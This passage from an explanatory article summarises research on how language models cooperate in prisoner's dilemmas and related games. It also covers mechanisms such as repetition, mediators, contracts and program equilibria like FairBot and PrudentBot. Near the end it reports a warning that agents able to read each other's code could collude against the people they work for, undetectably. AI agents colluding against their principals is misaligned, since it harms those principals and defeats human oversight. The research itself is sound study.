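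| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The improvement carried over to games that weren't in the training examples. The researchers selected those examples by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned a general habit of cooperating as well as a way of thinking about the future.

### How models describe and estimate their opponents

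In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros examined how often models' explanations mentioned their opponents. In a sample of these explanations, OpenAI's and Google's models each did so about three quarters of the time. Yet in a tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated 95.7% of the time.

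The models differed more in how they discussed the length of the game. Google's models mentioned it in about 95% of the sampled explanations, often with the exact probability, and OpenAI's in about 76%. When a game is likely to end this soon, defecting earns more even against a player who follows Trigger, about 5.3 points on average compared with 4 for cooperating. Gemini 2.5 Flash could have worked this out from the payoffs and the stated probability, without reasoning more deeply about its opponent. However, a written explanation may not describe what produced the move.

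In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined this link more closely by having a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. The prompt stated a 70% chance of another round and showed up to ten past rounds. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked which strategy the opponent was using and what the model would do. They measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

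The table compares results before any reasoning with results at the end of reasoning. It leaves out the opponent that played Trigger, because the best reply to Trigger depends on whether the model has already defected.

| Opponent | Best reply | Correct identification | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
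| Chooses at random | Defect | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% → 51% | 29% → 65% |

Before reasoning, the model was about 30% likely to defect against each of these opponents. Reasoning made it much more likely to defect against all of them, which improved its play against the first three but worsened its play against tit-for-tat.

The model's estimate of its opponent usually settled before its choice did, and changes in the estimate helped predict later changes in the choice. This suggests that the model reasons about the other player. But it was trying to identify a fixed rule, which takes only one layer of reasoning, and it often got the rule wrong. When it misidentified tit-for-tat, it had nearly always considered the right answer earlier in the same text and then abandoned it.

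The model's own defections made the task harder because tit-for-tat answers defection with defection. After a long run of mutual defection, the ten visible rounds look just like a game against a constant defector. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tested only one fairly small model, and only against opponents that never learn. Two learning models might influence each other differently.

### Three explanations

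Deeper reasoning about others has the least support as an explanation for why some models cooperate less. Affonso combined results from guessing games, the 11–20 game and centipede games into a score for strategic depth. All 25 models scored between 0.54 and 0.90, while the highest cooperation rate was 48 times the lowest. Such small differences in depth are unlikely to explain such a wide range of cooperation, although a model can also score well on these games by recalling familiar answers.

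Some reasoning models seem not to look far enough ahead. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often calculated the payoffs of a single turn and defected, even though the game was long. They also responded more to their opponents than standard models did, ending up near mutual defection against an opponent that tried to extort them and near mutual cooperation against a generous one.

A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes models more closely follow the payoffs they have calculated. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* tested models in a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. All three reasoning models cooperated every time, while earlier standard models did not. Each model had only one run per condition, but the result suggests that reasoning can raise cooperation when the payoffs reward it.

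The harmony game results also count against the second explanation, that models recognise textbook games and repeat the standard answer. A model that defects whenever a prompt resembles the prisoner's dilemma should have defected there too. Recognition may still play a part in other results, and could explain why a model takes the pot early in the centipede game even though it fails questions about the game.

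However, recognizing the game doesn't by itself predict whether a model will cooperate, because textbooks recommend defection in a single round and often praise tit-for-tat in repeated play. Partly for this reason, Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that their ten-round game was repeated. Teo suggests that models larger than those he tested may be able to carry out backward induction instead of recalling an answer. The last-round defections Affonso reports don't settle this, since a model could calculate or recall that single step.

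Training is the best explanation for the differences between developers and between versions of a model. In Affonso's data, the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time with and without its thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without. These comparisons probably understate the effect of reasoning, because the models still wrote some visible reasoning before choosing when thinking was off.

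Cooperation has also changed in opposite directions as models have improved. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. This suggests that better reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

Some failures to cooperate are hard to explain by payoffs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini withheld help from other agents, although they would have lost nothing by helping. Their private reasoning used the language of trade and bargaining, though the task had no market. No elimination argument leads to this behaviour, so a habit acquired in training is a more likely cause. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, rarely refused to help but still did badly because it lacked competence.

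However, training does not seem to give a model one fixed level of cooperation. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% to 100% of Li and Shirado's one-shot social dilemmas, but only 8% of the time in Affonso's games. Llama 3.3 70B contributed nearly everything in the public goods game with sanctions, but in Affonso's study it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after the opponent defected. The studies differed in wording, opponents and number of rounds, any of which could have changed the models' behaviour.

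## Arrangements that make cooperation depend less on depth

Language models cooperate so inconsistently that designers can't count on them to be generous. Designers can prompt or train a model to be more generous, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only if users and developers choose to do it. Agents can also get better at handling each other, for example by estimating a partner's order of theory of mind, watching for moves that fit no opponent they can model, or reading hints literally, as in off-belief learning. Designers can also change the game so that an agent can choose well without knowing how deeply its partner reasons.

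### An unknown end

The argument that undoes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma starts from the last round. Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability δ, so the players never know that a round is the last. Ben plays Trigger, which means that he cooperates until Ana defects and defects from then on. If Ana never defects, she earns 3 a round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If she defects now, she earns 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, of which she can expect δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

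3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½. Ana gains 2 by defecting now but loses 2 in every later round, so she should cooperate if she expects at least one more round on average. She faces the same comparison in every round, so she can't gain by defecting later either. Trigger is therefore a best response to Trigger whenever δ is at least ½. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 4 instead of 5, it would be ⅓.

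In a ten-round game, the argument for defecting in round one takes nine layers of belief. If the players don't know which round is last, Ana can work through any number of layers without reaching a round in which Ben is bound to defect. Her best choice still depends on what she expects Ben to do. If she thinks he either plays Trigger or always defects, she does better with Trigger when the probability that he plays it is above (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is 100% when δ is 50% and about 6% when δ is 90%.

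The game must have no known maximum length. If both players know that a server will shut down after at most 1,000 rounds, they will defect in round 1,000 if they reach it, and the backward argument starts again from that round.

Many other equilibria also exist when the end is unknown. Constant defection is a best response to constant defection at any δ. An equilibrium can also be lopsided. With a 75% chance of another round, Ana can defect in every third round while Ben always cooperates, provided that both switch to permanent defection after any departure from this pattern. In a long game she averages about 3.7 points a round and he averages 2, which is still more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that almost any behavior observed over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is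 consistent with equilibrium.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example of a game that happens only once. They also describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. In that model, as conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everybody to nobody.

### A public announcement

Rubinstein's two generals could exchange 99 messages and still not attack, because the sender of the last message never knew whether it had arrived. A single broadcast solves this problem if both generals hear it and each can see that the other does. The enemy's weakness then becomes common knowledge in one step, so neither general has to count layers of what each knows about the other's knowledge, and attacking together becomes an equilibrium.

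Both generals have to trust the broadcast channel. A failure is dangerous only if it affects one general and not the other, since both hold back if neither hears the broadcast. With the payoffs in that game, a general who hears the broadcast has to be more than two thirds sure that the other will act on it. Software agents may find it hard to be that sure. If an operator writes in Ana's prompt that Ben has received the same text, she has only the operator's statement to rely on.

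Announcing an intention helps players cooperate in some games but not in others. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a player who means to hunt hare gets 3 whatever their partner does, so they gain nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes nothing unless something enforces it, so Tewolde and colleagues leave non-binding talk off their list of cooperation mechanisms.

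A public announcement can also undermine cooperation. If someone credibly announced to the two service agents that both were perfectly rational, they would have every layer of belief needed to undercut each other down to quality 0. The same announcement would end cooperation in Kreps and colleagues' reputation model.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that can choose on a player's behalf. Suppose a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma publishes the following rule. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Ana's payoffs are then:

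| Ana's choice | Ben delegates | Ben cooperates himself | Ben defects himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, so Ana can choose it without predicting Ben. But it only weakly dominates defection. If she is certain that Ben will defect, she gains nothing by delegating, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

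A contract can make cooperation strictly dominant. Suppose that anyone who defects alone has to pay the other player 3. Cooperating then earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if they defect. Any payment above 2 would also make cooperation dominant. Ana needs only one layer of belief to decide whether to sign. She should sign if she expects Ben to defect without a contract.

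Both arrangements rely on something outside the game. The players must trust the mediator to follow its published rule, and somebody must enforce the contract. The players also need a way to pay each other in something both value.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as commitments that each side makes on condition that the other does the same. It also shows that cooperation can harm other people. If all the sellers in a market promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each of them.

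### How the arrangements compare in practice

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas that differ in how much reasoning it takes to reach the selfish outcome:

- In the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, defection dominates from the start.
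- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. The investor needs one layer of belief to conclude that investing doesn't pay.
- In a small traveler's dilemma with claims from $2 to $5, it takes three rounds of elimination to reach $2.

Without any mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

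The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, a model kept the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round. With reputation, it met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. With mediators and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, all the models voted, and they played under the winning proposal. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

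| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked best in the mixed group. Mediators did less well there, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning proposal. The gap closed once the population shifted away from weaker models. Repetition, which needs no third party, also did very well after the shift.

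Reputation did worst, perhaps because it still requires deep reasoning about others. A partner may have defected out of selfishness or to punish somebody else's defection. To tell which, a model has to check how the partner's earlier partners behaved, and then how their partners behaved. Models with access to this information did slightly worse than models without it, though the margins of error overlap.

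Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, so the theory does not explain why results differ so much among the four. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one combination.

### Programs that check for a copy

Programs that can read each other's code can make conditional commitments without a mediator. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate work at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. Each gets 40,000 units if both give to climate work, and 30,000 if both clean up their own towns. If only one gives to climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but if both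 funds use open-source software to decide, each program can read the other's code first.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium for games in which people submit programs that read each other's code and then choose the actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person would gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, Ana and Ben both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, Ana earns 3. If she submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she earns at most 1.

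Neither program has to predict anything, but the people who write them have to agree on the exact text. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that one extra space would make two such programs defect against each other.

### Programs that run each other

A more flexible program would run the other player's program and copy its choice. This works if only one player uses it. If Ana publishes such a program first, Ben does best to submit one that cooperates. But if both use it, Ana's program runs Ben's, which runs Ana's, which runs Ben's again, and neither ever reaches a decision.

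*Robust program equilibrium* (2018), a paper by Oesterheld, repairs this with a program that has two steps:

1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the other player's program as it would play against this one, and copy its choice.

Each program in the chain stops with probability *e*, so the chance that the chain continues beyond *n* programs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The average chain contains 1/*e* programs. If *e* is 0.05, the average is 20 (the first program and 19 nested simulations), and fewer than 1% of chains contain more than 100. The innermost program cooperates, the program that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the first. Two programs of this kind therefore always cooperate with each other.

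Each nested run corresponds to one layer of "what they think I think". A level-k player's choice can change with every layer, but here every depth leads to the same action, even if one program happens to go three layers deep and the other thirty.

To see whether Ben could gain by submitting something else, let *c* be the probability that his program cooperates with Ana's. His program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave well only when Ana's program is testing it. Ana's program therefore cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*, and Ben's expected payoff is

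1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*c* − (1 − *e*)*c*².

As long as *e* is at most one third, this is highest at *c* = 1, where he earns 3. If *e* is 0.05, a program that always defects earns him only 1.2.

The same limit applies to tit-for-tat in the repeated game. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. The player doesn't come out ahead on average if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, which matches a stopping probability of at most one third. *Robust program equilibrium* notes the similarity to tit-for-tat, and Kovarik (2024) proves a related result for agents that jointly watch nested simulations of their situation before they act. Their interaction is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so nested simulation can bring the benefits of an unknown end to a game that is played only once.

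Choosing a larger *e* shortens the chains, but it also makes an agent lose more to programs that always defect. Chain length matters because each link may be a full run of an agent that uses a lot of compute.

With three players, the method can fail because the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others, then at *e* = 0.05 each run starts an average of 1.9 more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many layers deep the simulations go, and each simulation receives a shortened list, so every chain of simulations ends. Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't reach all the equilibria that copy-checking programs can.

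### Programs that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that uses proofs instead of simulation. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

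Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, as a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows. The notation □*P* means "there is a proof of *P*". By Löb's theorem, if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove that □*P* implies *P*, then it can prove *P* itself. *A* stands for the statement that Ana's FairBot cooperates, and *B* for the statement that Ben's does.

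1. From the code, □*A* implies *B*, because Ben's program cooperates if it finds a proof that Ana's does. Likewise, □*B* implies *A*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each part, so □(*A* and *B*) implies *A* and *B*.
3. The system can prove step 2 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
4. Both programs find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

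The programs must look for proofs of cooperation, but they can otherwise differ and even be written in different programming languages. Oesterheld points out in his interview with Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels in the logic. If two programs defected whenever they could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, then by the same argument, both would defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

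A real program must eventually stop searching for proofs. Levine reports in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that two FairBots still cooperate if they search all proofs up to a sufficient length, but lists finding that length as an open problem. Researchers have since used computers to check proofs of this kind of cooperation.

Developers do not all have to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent and a program that searches for proofs can cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

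### What open code requires

Proofs require code that a program can analyse. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids this difficulty because it only requires running the other agent. But accurately simulating a language-model agent would require its parameters, prompt and memory, which a competitor may not want to share. Oesterheld gives the example of trading firms, which have good reason to hide how their programs work.

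The code that a program reads must be the code that the other side runs. In a tournament, the organisers can ensure this by running the submitted programs themselves. In a deal between two companies, Ben could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Ana then needs a trusted party or a technical check to confirm what he is running, so she still has to trust that party or check, though no longer Ben's intentions.

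Openness can also help agents cooperate against the people they work for. Levine warns that agents able to read each other might collude in ways that people could neither match nor detect.

Even with perfectly open code, the designers have to choose among equilibria. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. So are two programs that check for an agreed text under which Ben always cooperates and Ana cooperates only 60% of the time, which earns her 3.8 and him 1.8. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium assumes the designers are rational and leaves open how the agents should reason. The designers may then have to predict one another, much as the agents would have. Levine describes one attempt to avoid this, in which Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes to the agents' options and incentives that leave no designer worse off, however the agents would have played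 the original game.
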